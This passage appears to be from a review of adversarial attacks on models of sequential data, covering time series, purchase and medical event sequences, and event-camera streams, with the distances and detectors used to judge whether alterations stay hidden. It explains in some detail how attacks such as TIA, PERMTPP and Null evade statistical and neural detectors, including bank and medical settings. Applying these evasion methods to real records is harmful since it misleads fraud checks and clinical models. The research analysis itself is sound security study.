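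The largest listening test, reported in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), used 18,000 pairs of original and altered ten-second music clips, each rated by at least five volunteers. In another 45,000 trials, listeners heard an original with two altered versions and chose the version more similar to the original. The researchers compared existing audio measures with these judgements and concluded that they needed a new one that matches listeners better. Researchers still lack a fully satisfactory measure even for sound, where the science of perception is most advanced.

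### How a detector measures irregularity

A program can look for alterations without having the original by checking whether a series is more irregular than real ones usually are. Abdu-Aguye and colleagues built such a detector in 2020, using two measures, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains both measures and tests how well they work against a wider range of models.

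Sample entropy measures how often a pattern that repeats goes on repeating. Take every stretch of w consecutive values and count the pairs of stretches that match, meaning that no two corresponding values differ by as much as a tolerance r. Call this count B. Then extend every stretch by one value, count the matching pairs again, and call that count A. The sample entropy is

SE = −log(A / B)

The entropy is close to 0 when nearly every match continues, because A is then close to B, and about 0.69 when only half continue. The tolerance is usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation.

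Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures how far a series strays from its local trends. It subtracts the average from every value and takes running totals, then cuts the totals into windows of w values and fits a straight line to each window. If Tᵢ is the running total at step i, Lᵢ is the height of the fitted line there and n is the length of the series, the fluctuation is

F(w) = √( (1/n) Σ (Tᵢ − Lᵢ)² )

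The two measures detect different kinds of change. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a standard attack called BIM, which takes many small steps, altered all 128 points of a series. The series' sample entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.30, meaning the share of matches that continued fell from about 92% to 74%. The fluctuation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11, probably because small ups and downs largely cancel in a running total. Another attack, SparseFool, changed only four points, but by large amounts. The sample entropy stayed at 0.08, while the fluctuation rose to 0.12.

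### Can an attack keep these measures normal?

Kim and colleagues trained detectors on both measures, using windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 values, and tested them on 55 public datasets. Each attack was supposed to change values by at most 0.1. In calm stretches, a change of 0.1 can be as large as the signal itself and so destroy the local trend.

Their own attack, TIA, discourages large changes where the series varies little. If one stretch varies a tenth as much as the one that varies most, the target there is a change of at most 0.01. TIA also changes only the stretches that affect the model most, leaving most of the series unaltered. In the example above, it changed five points and left both measures at 0.08.

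The table shows the average share of series that the detector correctly classified as original or altered. Guessing would give 0.50. The last three columns, from a separate test, show the share of altered series that both got past a detector and fooled the classifier. FGSM is the one-step attack.

| Model under attack | Detected: FGSM | Detected: BIM | Detected: TIA | Fooled both: FGSM | Fooled both: BIM | Fooled both: TIA |
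|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 6.1% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 6.2% | 16.2% | 52.9% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 44.4% |

The paper's text gives the averages for the standard attacks as 0.83 for FGSM and 0.79 for BIM in one place, but as 0.86 and 0.82 in another. The table's figures average 0.87 and 0.82 across the three models, which is close to the second pair, so the first pair seems to be a mistake.

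TIA seems to succeed even against a detector trained on its output. For the test in the last three columns, Kim and colleagues trained the detector on all three attacks. For the detection rates, they imply, but do not state, that they trained a new detector for each attack. The detector still relied on the same two measures, though, so one that used other features might catch more.

TIA can be detected, despite the paper's title. Its average detection rate is above chance for all three models, and on one dataset of starlight measurements the detector was right 90% of the time when the target was the recurrent network. Results varied just as widely for the standard attacks. The detector was right at least 98% of the time on the OliveOil dataset, but its accuracy never exceeded 53% on PigArtPressure. Added jitter is probably easier to detect in a smooth series than in one that is already rough.

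### Training an attack against a neural detector

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, replace these fixed measures with a neural network, called a discriminator, that learns to recognise altered series. They first train it on strong attacks and then on weaker and weaker ones, cutting the strength by 20% each time until its accuracy falls to 90% or less. The attack then searches for a series that raises

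L(f(x′), y) − α log D(x′)

The first part is the classifier's loss, and D(x′) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the series was altered. The weight α sets how important staying hidden is in the attack.

Sokerin and colleagues score an attack's effect on each network as 1 minus F1, a measure of accuracy that takes both missed cases and false alarms into account. They call the score "efficiency" for the classifier and "concealability" for the discriminator. These are the averages over six datasets and four kinds of network:

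| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard iterative attack | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth attack by Pialla and colleagues | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| New attack, losses added | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| New attack, harmonic mean of the losses | 0.819 | 0.800 |

As a rough guide, if the discriminator raised no false alarms, these scores would mean it caught about 61% of the series altered by the standard attack and about 7% of those altered by the version that adds the losses.

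These figures are much more favourable to the attacker than Kim and colleagues' results, at least partly because of how the test works. Sokerin and colleagues trained the discriminator only on ordinary attacks, then used the same frozen discriminator to guide the new attack. Concealability therefore measures how well the attack evades a detector that guided it and was never trained on it. They also report the best result from each search over the attack's settings. Their method did poorly when applied to SimBA, which changes points at random and doesn't use the model's gradients.

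The paper also describes the new attack as hard for people to detect. Its evidence is a set of plots in which the altered series have fewer visible flaws, and no one outside the research team judged them.

### Where people and detectors disagree

None of these studies gave the same altered series to both people and a detector, so any comparison is indirect. People and detectors both seem good at spotting jagged noise. Han and colleagues' specialists found it in 95% of pairs, and Kim and colleagues' detectors were right about 78% to 88% of the time. Smoothing makes the changes harder for both to spot. The specialists' success fell to 62%, and Sokerin and colleagues' discriminators had much more trouble catching Pialla's smooth attack than the standard one. However, those discriminators had been trained on a version of Pialla's attack without the smoothing.

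Altered single heartbeats seem hard for both people and statistical tests to spot. Wessell's readers judged heartbeats from two public datasets, ECG200 and ECG5000, and Kim and colleagues tested their detectors on the same two. Even against standard attacks, the detectors were right only 50% to 68% of the time on ECG200, but 72% to 86% on ECG5000. Wessell's readers were right about 54% of the time, if real and altered heartbeats count equally. The two studies used different attacks, so these figures can't show whether people or detectors are better.

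Some changes that this kind of detector would miss would be obvious to a person. A cardiologist would immediately notice a heartbeat trace turned upside down, but its sample entropy and fluctuation would be exactly the same, because neither measure depends on which way is up. Conversely, people cannot hear masked sound, but a program can still measure it in the recording.

People also interpret what they notice. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study saw small irregularities and thought the equipment had caused them. A detector only compares numbers with a threshold, so it may raise an alarm over changes that a doctor would dismiss, including real instrument noise.

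Neither people nor statistical tests would catch an attacker who swapped a patient's heart recording for a genuine one from somebody else, because nothing in it would look unnatural. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings could reveal the swap, since heart signals are often as individual as fingerprints. A subtle adversarial example would probably pass that check, because most of the recording would still be the patient's own.

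## What counts as a small change to a sequence of timed events?

In event data such as purchases, social media posts, clinic visits and system logs, each event has a time and usually a type, such as "groceries" or "failed login". A heart monitor records a value at every time step, but a purchase history has no entries between purchases, so the length of each gap is also information.

Researchers often describe sequences of timed events with a marked temporal point process, a probability model of when the next event will happen and what type (or "mark") it will be. Its main component is the intensity λ(t | H), the expected rate of events at time t given the history H of earlier events. The probability of an event in a very short interval dt is about λ(t | H) dt. If the intensity is 2 per hour, the chance of an event in the next minute is about 2/60, or 3%.

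In a Hawkes process, which suits events that come in bursts, each event temporarily raises the rate:

λ(t | H) = μ + β Σ exp(−(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all events before t. Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models*, simulated such a process with μ = 1 and β = 0.8. After an isolated event, the rate jumps from 1 to 1.8, then falls to about 1.3 one time unit later. Newer models replace the formula with a neural network that summarises the history, and they also estimate the probability of each event type.

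### A distance built from elapsed times

Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, introduce what they believe is the first attack on these models, called PERMTPP. It alters past events so that the model makes bad predictions about the time and type of later ones. They sort both versions by time and define the distance between them as

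Dist = Σ |(tᵢ′ − t₁′) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ × (number of positions where the types differ)

Here tᵢ and tᵢ′ are the times of the i-th event in the original and altered versions, and ρ is a weight that the researcher chooses. The first part compares the time elapsed since the first event. (The printed formula has an extra index that would cancel the penalty for a simple exchange of two events, but the paper's own example counts it.)

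Suppose events of four different types, A, B, C and D, occur at times 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Change | Altered sequence | Time part | Type penalties | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to every time | A 11, B 12, C 13, D 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay B by 0.9 | A 1, B 2.9, C 3, D 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Delay B by 1.2 | A 1, C 3, B 3.2, D 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 + 2ρ |
| Delay A by 0.9 | A 1.9, B 2, C 3, D 4 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
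| Exchange B and C | A 1, C 2, B 3, D 4 | 0 | 2 | 2ρ |
| Exchange A and D | D 1, B 2, C 3, A 4 | 0 | 2 | 2ρ |

The largest shift in the table has a distance of 0, because it doesn't change how long after A each event happens. Delaying B by slightly more than 1 puts it after C, and the distance jumps by two type penalties. Chakraborty and colleagues point out both effects and conclude that an attacker can't control this distance just by limiting how far each event moves.

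The other rows show that delaying A by 0.9 counts three times as much as delaying B by 0.9, because it changes the elapsed time of all three later events. In a sequence of 300 events, it would count 299 times as much. Swapping B and C moves each event by a full unit but adds nothing to the time part, because the sorted list of times stays the same. Swapping A and D moves each event three times as far, yet gives the same distance as swapping B and C.

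Whether exchanging B and C is a smaller change than delaying B by 0.9 depends on ρ. The exchange has a distance of 0.2 if ρ is 0.1 and 10 if ρ is 5. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours also changes the comparison, because it multiplies the time part of the distance by 60 but does not change the type penalties unless the researcher also changes ρ.

Chakraborty and colleagues measure time from the first event because most datasets don't record when monitoring began. They say that if they assumed a fixed starting time instead, the distance would be very sensitive to that choice. That seems wrong for this formula, because a starting time subtracted from both versions cancels out, leaving |tᵢ′ − tᵢ|. Measuring from the first event also misses a shift of the whole sequence, which an auditor may well notice. If an attacker moves a day's purchases by ten hours, some of them may fall in the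 middle of the night or no longer match the shop's records.

### Adding and removing events

This distance pairs the first event with the first, the second with the second and so on, so it works only if both sequences have the same number of events. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted it from a version of the Wasserstein distance that Xiao and colleagues had developed for training models to generate realistic events. The older distance has no type penalty, but it does allow unequal lengths. It pairs events in order and charges each leftover event for the time remaining until the end of the observation window, T. If the original has n events and the altered version has m, with m larger,

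Dist = Σ |tᵢ − tᵢ′| (for i = 1 to n) + Σ (T − tᵢ′) (for i = n + 1 to m)

Suppose the window in the example ends at time 10. Inserting an event at 0.5 misaligns all four pairs, as it does with an Lp norm, and the times within those pairs differ by 3.5 in total. The leftover event at 4 is 6 from the end of the window, which brings the distance to 9.5. Inserting an event at 9.5 instead gives a distance of 0.5. In general, an event inserted at time s adds T − s, so an attacker with a limited budget would do best to insert events near the end. This may be the wrong incentive if the observer is a fraud analyst, who probably looks at the latest transactions first.

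### Choosing the order first

If an attacker adds noise to the times and then sorts the events, the order can change in ways that are hard to control. PERMTPP therefore chooses the new order first, then adjusts the times so that they increase in that order. If it chooses A, C, B, D in the example, the original times become 1, 3, 2 and 4, so it has to move B, C or both. It could, for instance, delay B by 1.2, from 2 to 3.2.

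Four events have 24 possible orders, but 51 events, the average in one of the datasets, have more than 10⁶⁶, too many to try. The attack can't adjust an order gradually either, since an event is either before another or after it. PERMTPP solves this with a "soft" permutation, a table of fractions in which every row and every column adds up to 1. For example, if the second row is 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0, the second position holds 30% of event B and 70% of event C. If B happens at time 2 and C at time 3, the provisional time for that position is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7. The attack can change these fractions slightly and calculate whether the model's predictions get worse.

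A neural network produces the table by scoring how well each event fits each position. The attack makes the scores positive, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each row and column adds up to about 1. A temperature setting controls how close the table's fractions are to 0 or 1. At very low temperatures the order is almost definite, but small changes to the scores then have almost no effect and the network stops learning. A second network produces the time adjustments, with a penalty if they put events out of order.

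The search uses a slightly different distance from the one in the definition. It compares clock times directly, so adding 10 to the times of all four events would count as 40 instead of 0. It also replaces the number of mismatched types with an estimate based on the model's own probabilities. Comparing clock times is probably an improvement, because the definition's distance would count moving all the past events 10 units later as no change, even though a model that predicts the next event one unit after the last would then make its forecast 10 units late.

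### How well the attack worked

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PERMTPP on sequences from Taobao (a shopping site), Twitter, electricity use and health. They compared it with four attacks adapted from work on images and regular time series. These results are for an attacker who had the exact model under attack. "Best rival" is the most damaging of the four adapted attacks on each measure.

| Dataset | Time error: no attack | Time error: PERMTPP | Time error: best rival | Types right: no attack | Types right: PERMTPP | Types right: best rival |
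|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 0.973 | 1.350 | 1.309 | 43.70% | 9.21% | 18.43% |
| Twitter | 0.082 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 60.45% | 55.84% | 58.90% |
| Electricity | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 92.95% | 87.96% | 92.78% |
| Health | 0.036 | 0.230 | 0.155 | 63.68% | 42.64% | 62.87% |

PERMTPP reduced the accuracy of event-type predictions more than any other attack on all four datasets. When the attacker had to develop the attack on a separately trained copy of the model, it still cut accuracy to 15.97% on Taobao, but only to 61.67% on Health. Chakraborty and colleagues say PERMTPP beat the other attacks in 14 of 16 comparisons across both settings. Their table shows 13, because another attack caused larger time errors on Twitter in both settings and on Electricity in one.

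A fair comparison requires every attack to make equally large changes. The other attacks had no direct control over the distance, so Chakraborty and colleagues could only keep the distances within 10% of each other. The results table doesn't list the distances. They say that the change must be "small enough to be undetectable", but they report no test of whether people or anomaly detectors would notice it. The results therefore show only how much damage PERMTPP does at roughly a given distance.

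### What an anomaly detector measures

Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, developed a detector that doesn't need the original sequence. They first train a point process model on normal sequences. They then stretch and compress time so that the model expects one event per unit of the new time. If the model is right, a normal sequence now looks like random events with a constant average rate of 1. The detector calculates

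ψ = (1/V) Σ wᵢ²

where V is the length of the window in the new time and the wᵢ are the gaps between events, including the gaps at either end. In long normal sequences ψ is close to 2. Bursts followed by long silences raise it, and evenly spaced events lower it. The detector flags a sequence whose ψ is unusually high or low compared with the training sequences.

If the four events at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the earlier example are all of one type, and the model expects one event per unit of time in a window from 0 to 5, then every gap is 1 and ψ is 1. For normal sequences in a window this short, ψ averages about 1.6. Delaying the second event by 0.9 raises ψ to 1.32, and a delay of 1.2 raises it to 1.34. Both delays bring ψ closer to the normal average because the original events were unusually evenly spaced. Moving a sequence further from its original can therefore give it a more normal score on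 this detector.

Shchur and colleagues score detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they corrupted 1% of the network packets in a test system, ψ scored 95.5 on the server logs, compared with 75.9 for the model's likelihood and 57.4 for a standard test of event times. But on earthquake records from one region in California, a standard test of the gaps between events scored 98.7 and ψ scored 92.6. They acknowledge that no single statistic can be best for every kind of anomaly.

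ψ can miss events that are too evenly spaced. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sequence with half the usual number of events, all exactly 2 units apart. Its ψ is 2, the normal value. The paper's detector, CADES, combines a score for event times with a score for gaps. It sets its threshold using normal sequences held back from training, which keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level. With that level at 5%, CADES flagged 98.4% of the sequences from the same California region, compared with 69.2% for ψ.

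The anomalies in these tests were system faults, simulated changes and earthquakes from unfamiliar regions, not adversarial examples. PERMTPP limits how far a sequence moves from its original, but it doesn't directly limit ψ or either of the scores in CADES. Testing PERMTPP's adversarial sequences against these detectors would be an obvious next step.

### Which purchases can an attacker change?

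Bank customers can make new purchases but can't change past ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) therefore studied attacks that only add purchases to the end of a customer's record, as well as attacks that replace earlier purchases. Each purchase had a merchant category, an amount and a time. In one dataset, where records averaged 86 purchases, adding two purchases changed the predicted age group of up to 55% of customers.

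Fursov and colleagues measured an attack's size by how many purchases it inserted, deleted or replaced. They also trained a neural network to tell altered records from real ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for two datasets, one used to predict age and the other to predict whether a customer would leave the bank.

| Attack | Edits: age | Detector right: age | Edits: leaving | Detector right: leaving |
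|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace purchases with ones a language model finds likely | 12.87 | 50.0% | 14.78 | 66.1% |
| Add purchases that a language model finds likely | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 96.7% |
| Replace purchases using the model's gradients | 1.79 | 49.3% | 8.69 | 80.0% |
| Add purchases using the model's gradients | 4 | 100.0% | 4 | 99.1% |

The detector caught nearly every attack that added two purchases but did no better than guessing against one that replaced about 13, so the number of edits is a poor guide to what this detector catches. Added purchases are probably easy to catch because they always appear in the same place. The gradient attack that adds purchases also kept choosing the same few categories, and only 11% of its additions were in categories the customer had used before. The most realistic attacks in the study were therefore the easiest to detect, although the attacker did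 not also try to fool the detector.

In a separate test, Fursov and colleagues also limited how much an added purchase could cost. A single purchase of at most 300 changed the prediction for 91% of customers, and raising the limit to 100,000 increased this only to 96%. The attacker probably had the target model itself, because these success rates are so much higher than in the first test. The model seems to have relied mainly on the purchase category, so a spending limit did little to stop the attack.

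Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, used similar rules in a competition to attack and defend a model that predicts loan defaults. Attackers could change at most ten of each customer's 300 or more transactions. Each amount had to be within a slightly narrowed version of the range seen for its merchant category. The organisers wanted the records to look authentic because banks often have software that detects and ignores fake transactions.

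The best attack with full access to the model reduced the model's score from about 0.69 to 0.25, where 0.5 is chance, so the model tended to rate defaulters as safer than other customers. Even the best attacks had only a slight effect on unfamiliar models. The range rule checks each amount separately, so ten purchases could all pass and still look strange together.

### Steps that have to happen in order

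In a business process, swapping even two events can produce an impossible record. If a bank verifies a customer's documents before checking their credit, its log should never show these steps reversed. In *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024), Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore aim for "realistic" changes instead of imperceptible ones.

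One attack uses a position rule, which allows an activity at a given step only if some case in the log already has it at that step. This removes some impossible records but not all. If one real case has the credit check third and another has document verification fourth, the rule allows an altered case with both, even though verification should come before the credit check.

Their other main approach trains a neural network to compress real cases into short lists of numbers and reconstruct them. Latent sampling, one of the attacks that use this network, slightly changes the compressed version of a case and reconstructs a new case from it. The results below are for loan applications, where the original cases averaged 31 events. The edit distance here compares activities instead of letters and also allows swaps.

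| Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Transport distance | Distance between compressed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the last event | 14% | 1.00 | 6.10 | 0.0013 |
| Change three events, with the position rule | 12% | 3.00 | 6.18 | 0.0071 |
| Change every event | 41% | 29.40 | 4.20 | 0.0201 |
| Latent sampling | 66% | 31.11 | 15.11 | 0.0185 |

Changing every event altered the sequence least when measured by transport distance, but nearly the most when measured by edit distance. Latent sampling had the highest success rate in the table, but it needed about as many edits as there were events in the original, so the result was practically a new case.

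Stevens and colleagues consider attacks like latent sampling subtle enough to be hard to detect. They base this on thresholds for the edit and transport distances, not on anyone's judgement of the cases. Someone with the original log would surely notice 31 edits, but someone who sees only the new case might not if the network has learned the rules of the process well.

### Changing a patient's history

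Attacks on medical records began partly as a way to study the models. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used them to find the events and measurements that a model's predictions were most sensitive to. *MedAttacker* (2021) describes an attack that treats a record as a series of visits and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

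Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) argue in *SurvAttack* that counting the changed entries is too simple, because some diagnoses are far more informative about a patient's health than others. Their attack adds, removes or replaces diagnosis and drug codes. It takes new codes from the same group as the original in a standard medical classification, but codes in the same group can contradict each other, such as those for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, or for open and closed fractures of the same bone. The attack therefore accepts a related code only if more than 75% of the records with the original code also contain the new one.

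A neural network then turns the original and altered records into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be at least 0.90. Within these limits, the attack severely disrupted four models that predict how long patients will go without acute kidney injury. One of them put 69% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order before the attack and only 6% after it.

The attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. A doctor who knew the patient would hardly call this a small change, even if the two vectors are similar. It also raises doubts about validity, because Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely. A model that predicts an earlier injury for the altered record may therefore be correct, given that history.

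## What counts as a hidden change to an event camera's output?

An ordinary camera measures the brightness of every pixel at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and reports only changes. If L is the logarithm of the brightness, a pixel produces an event when

|L(now) − L(at the pixel's last event)| ≥ C

where C is a fixed threshold. Lee and Myung (2022), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, write each event as four numbers (x, y, t, p): the pixel's two coordinates, the time, and the polarity, which is +1 if the pixel got brighter and −1 if it got darker. These cameras time events to the microsecond, and a recording of one hand gesture can contain more than 100,000 events.

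A single event carries little information, so most programs divide a recording into time windows and collect the events in each window into a grid, much like a frame of video. An integer grid holds the number of events at each pixel, while a binary grid holds a 1 if there were any and a 0 if there were none. Neither grid records when in the window an event happened.

Many of the models under attack are spiking neural networks. Each unit in such a network adds up its input, and the total decays over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, and the total resets to zero. Because the total decays, the timing of the input can affect whether the unit spikes.

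### Counting events and measuring delays

The simplest measure is the number of events that an attacker adds or removes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) criticized an earlier paper by Marchisio and colleagues for not reporting this number, and ran that paper's attack themselves to measure it. They used 200-millisecond clips from DVS Gesture, a dataset of people making 11 kinds of hand and arm movement. The earlier attack changed a median of about 227,000 grid entries per clip. Their own attack, SpikeFool, needed to change as few as 116 and still succeeded on 97.6% of clips.

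The count depends on how finely the program divides time. Büchel and colleagues cut the same clips into 100 time bins instead of 20 for a test on a chip built for spiking networks. The successful attacks changed the number of events by a median of 903, or 9.3%. The network on the chip was also slightly different, so the finer bins may not explain the whole increase.

The count also doesn't show where the events are. SpikeFool often puts them in small patches in key parts of the picture. These may be easier to see than the same number of events spread across it, as people found with altered pixels around a cat's eyes. Büchel and colleagues argue that SpikeFool is stealthier than a rival attack that adds more events, but their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures.

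Lee and Myung mainly changed the times of existing events. They limited each shift to

ε / (B × f)

where B is the number of time windows and f reflects how quickly the camera's movement repeats. A model with more windows has narrower ones, so a smaller shift is enough to disturb it. With ten windows and shifts of up to a tenth of the recording, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of recordings of pictures of objects. Adding events without moving any succeeded on only 14.7%.

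When Lee and Myung gave these altered recordings, made for a ten-window model, to a model with a single window, only 0.72% fooled it. Attacks made for the single-window model fooled the ten-window model 27.5% of the time. They think this is because changes spread over several narrow windows merge in the wide one. The result was an early sign that the same change can be large for one model and nearly absent for another.

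### Treating events as points in space

Some newer models treat each event as a point with coordinates x, y and t instead of using a grid. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacks such models and measures the changes with distances borrowed from work on three-dimensional shapes. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one recording to the nearest point in the other, usually calculated in both directions. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these nearest-point distances.

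Suppose a pixel has events at 1, 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds, and an attacker delays the second event. Ren and colleagues' search penalises only the average distance from each altered event to the nearest original one. Delaying the event by 0.5 milliseconds gives an average of 0.5 / 4, or 0.125. Delaying it by 0.9 milliseconds gives 0.025, because the event is then 0.1 from the original event at 3. The larger delay therefore counts as the smaller change. Measuring from each original event to the nearest altered one fixes this, because the original event at 2 is then 0.9 from its nearest neighbour. The Hausdorff distance for the larger delay is also 0.9.

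These distances also combine pixels with time, so they depend on how many milliseconds count as much as one pixel. Ren and colleagues add two measures that focus on timing. Normalised temporal perturbation is the average shift as a share of the recording's length:

NTP = (1/N) Σ |tᵢ′ − tᵢ| / (t_max − t_min)

For the delay of 0.9, this is 0.9 / (4 × 3), or 7.5%. Temporal surface consistency compares two "time surfaces", which are pictures where each pixel's value reflects how recently it had an event. If S and S′ are the two surfaces and Ω is the set of pixels compared, then

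TSC = (1/|Ω|) Σ |S(u, v) − S′(u, v)|

Despite the name, a lower value means the recordings are more alike. The usual kind of time surface uses only the latest event at each pixel. The delay would not change the final surface, because the last event is still at 4.

Ren and colleagues' attack succeeded on every recording in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Against the EventMamba model on recordings of objects, it shifted events in time by an average of 0.08% of the recording's length, half as much as C&W, the standard attack that penalises distance. Its Chamfer distance was also about half that of C&W, but its Hausdorff distance was twice as large, so most of its events stayed closer to the originals while its worst outlier lay further away.

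The attack can give an event a position between two pixels, which no real camera would report. A program that checked the coordinates could detect this immediately, however small the distances were. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they study the model's input, not what a sensor could produce.

### Moving events without adding any

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, allow an attacker to change only the timing. Every event keeps its pixel and polarity, and no two events from the same pixel and polarity may share a time bin. If δᵢ is the number of bins by which event i moves, the attacker works under one of three limits:

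- the largest single shift, max |δᵢ|
- the total shift, Σ |δᵢ|
- the number of events with δᵢ ≠ 0

The search first gives each event a probability of moving to each time bin, which is a soft version of the problem like the one in the PERMTPP attack on sequences of purchases. It then places the events one by one so that the result obeys the rules. It measures the model's loss on this valid result, but uses the soft version to work out how to improve the attack.

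On DVS Gesture, with a binary grid and a spiking network called VGGSNN, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time when every event could move by one bin, and 98.9% of the time when 4,000 events could move any distance. Those 4,000 were 2.45% of the events, whereas 400 events were 14.2% of the total in N-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Comparing raw counts between datasets would therefore be misleading.

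The number of time bins matters even more. With the limit still at 4,000 events, success on DVS Gesture fell from 98.9% with 10 bins to 48.0% with 20 and 13.3% with 40. Yu and colleagues argue that finer bins leave more separate entries in a binary grid, so the attacker has to move more of them for the same effect.

Yu and colleagues' comparison with attacks that add and remove events also depends on what counts as one change. They count moving an event as one change, although it alters two grid entries, emptying one and filling another. For the other attacks, they count each altered entry separately. With a limit of 4,000 changes, their retiming attack beat the Sparse Dynamic Attack (SDA) of Lun and colleagues by 98.9% to 85.0% on the VGGSNN network and by 98.5% to 91.2% on ResNet18. If every altered entry counted as a change, the same limit would allow only 2,000 moved events against SDA's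 4,000 changes. The retiming attack then leads by only 87.2% to 85.0% on VGGSNN and loses by 67.9% to 91.2% on ResNet18.

Yu and colleagues consider the attack realistic because real sensors already have some timing noise. But if ten equal bins divide a 300-millisecond N-MNIST recording, an event in the middle of one bin must move 15 milliseconds to reach the next. That seems like a lot of noise for a sensor that times events to the microsecond.

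They also argue that a program that checks the number of events at each pixel would find nothing wrong. This is true of the total for the whole recording, but moving an event from one window to another changes the counts for both windows.

### A change that disappears from the count

*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by keeping every event in its original window. For example, if a pixel has events in the first two bins of a four-bin window, an attacker can move the second event to bin 4.

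| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Count of 2 |
| Events, altered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Count of 2 |
| Spiking unit's total, original | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Fires in bin 2 |
| Spiking unit's total, altered | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | Never fires |

The spiking unit in this example adds 1 for each event, loses half its total at every step and fires when the total reaches 1.4. The original events arrive close enough together to make it fire, but the altered ones are too far apart. A program that receives only the number of events in the window gets 2 in both cases.

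Dipu and colleagues call such a program an observer and write A(X) for what it receives from a recording X. An altered recording X′ is exactly stealthy to that observer if

A(X′) = A(X)

Their proposition on restricted detection follows directly. For any detector D that receives only A's output,

D(A(X′)) = D(A(X))

Even a detector that makes random choices raises the alarm equally often for both recordings, so its rate of correct detections can't exceed its rate of false alarms. This is the simplest case of a more general limit on detection. A better design or more training data wouldn't help. But the guarantee doesn't apply to a detector that receives the original event times.

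Someone watching a video made from the event counts in each time window would see the same video before and after the attack. Similarly, adding invisible characters to text leaves it unchanged on the screen.

An observer's blind space is the set of changes it cannot detect. For an observer that adds up events, this is the null space of A, the set of changes Δ for which AΔ = 0. The values in a window of four bins can change in four independent directions, and keeping the total fixed removes one, so the blind space contains 3/4 of them. For a window of S bins the share is (S − 1)/S, or 87.5% for the eight-bin windows in most of Dipu and colleagues' tests. These shares somewhat overstate the attacker's freedom, because events come in whole numbers and an attacker can't take one from an empty bin.

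A second observer may receive different information from the same recording. If its windows begin two bins later, a boundary falls between bins 2 and 3 in the example. Its counts for the two halves change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, so it does receive a different input. The proposition on intersecting blind spaces covers any number of such observers:

Null(A₁) ∩ Null(A₂) ∩ … ∩ Null(A_M) = Null([A₁; A₂; …; A_M])

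The brackets on the right mean stacking all the observers' calculations into one. A change is hidden from every observer exactly when it is hidden from this combined observer. Adding an observer can shrink the common blind space but never enlarge it.

### Finding harmful moves in the blind space

Dipu and colleagues' attack, Null, calculates how much moving an event from one bin to another in the same window would raise the model's loss. It makes the most damaging moves first and recalculates as it goes. In their main test on DVS Gesture, they divided each recording into 160 bins, grouped these into 20 windows, and allowed Null to move up to 10% of the events. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs of each model.

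| Model | Null | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 98.67% | 2.21% |
| ConvSNN, a spiking network | 81.56% | 0.56% |
| Event Transformer | 50.96% | 1.08% |
| SEW-ResNet, a spiking network | 34.06% | 0.82% |

The random moves also stayed within their windows. For the GRU and the transformer, they had the same sizes and directions as Null's moves but affected different events. The models can therefore tolerate a lot of jitter, but not in carefully chosen places.

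A different search method did about as well as Null's. It allows fractions of events during the search, then rounds the result to whole events. With the same number of gradient calculations, it fooled ConvSNN 84.50% of the time, so the weakness doesn't depend on Null's way of searching.

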